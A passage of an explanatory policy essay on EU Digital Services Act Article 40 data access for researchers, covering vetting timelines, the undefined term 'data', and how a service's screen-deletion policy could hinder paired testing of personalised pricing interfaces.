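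The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two ways for researchers to obtain data. Independent researchers can get data that is already publicly accessible on the service, which would probably exclude a plan picker that only one customer can see. Vetted researchers at research institutions can apply for non-public data to study systemic risks, including risks to consumer protection. A national authority should decide within 80 working days whether to request the data from the company. By 19 May 2026, authorities had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

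The law does not define "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues that platforms use this gap to offer aggregated, predefined datasets. A table of average prices by country would be useless for a paired test. Researchers need the individual screens and profiles, or a way to have the operator run their requests on its own system.

Regulators can demand data under a separate part of Article 40 without going through the vetting process (van de Kerkhof, 2025, *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*). They still have to know what to ask for, and they may not be able to learn that from the companies' own reports. Very large services must assess the risks their designs create, but a DSA Observatory policy brief found that three rounds of these assessments rarely dealt meaningfully with interface design.

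A company can also ask the authority to change a request because the data do not exist. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, and an operator that deletes screens after 30 days unless the user buys something would by then have kept mainly the screens that led to sales. The operator can reduce this problem by storing anonymous counts of defaults, positions and prices for each type of profile before deleting the screens. Researchers could then see any gap between profile types and ask the operator to run a paired test to find out why it exists.
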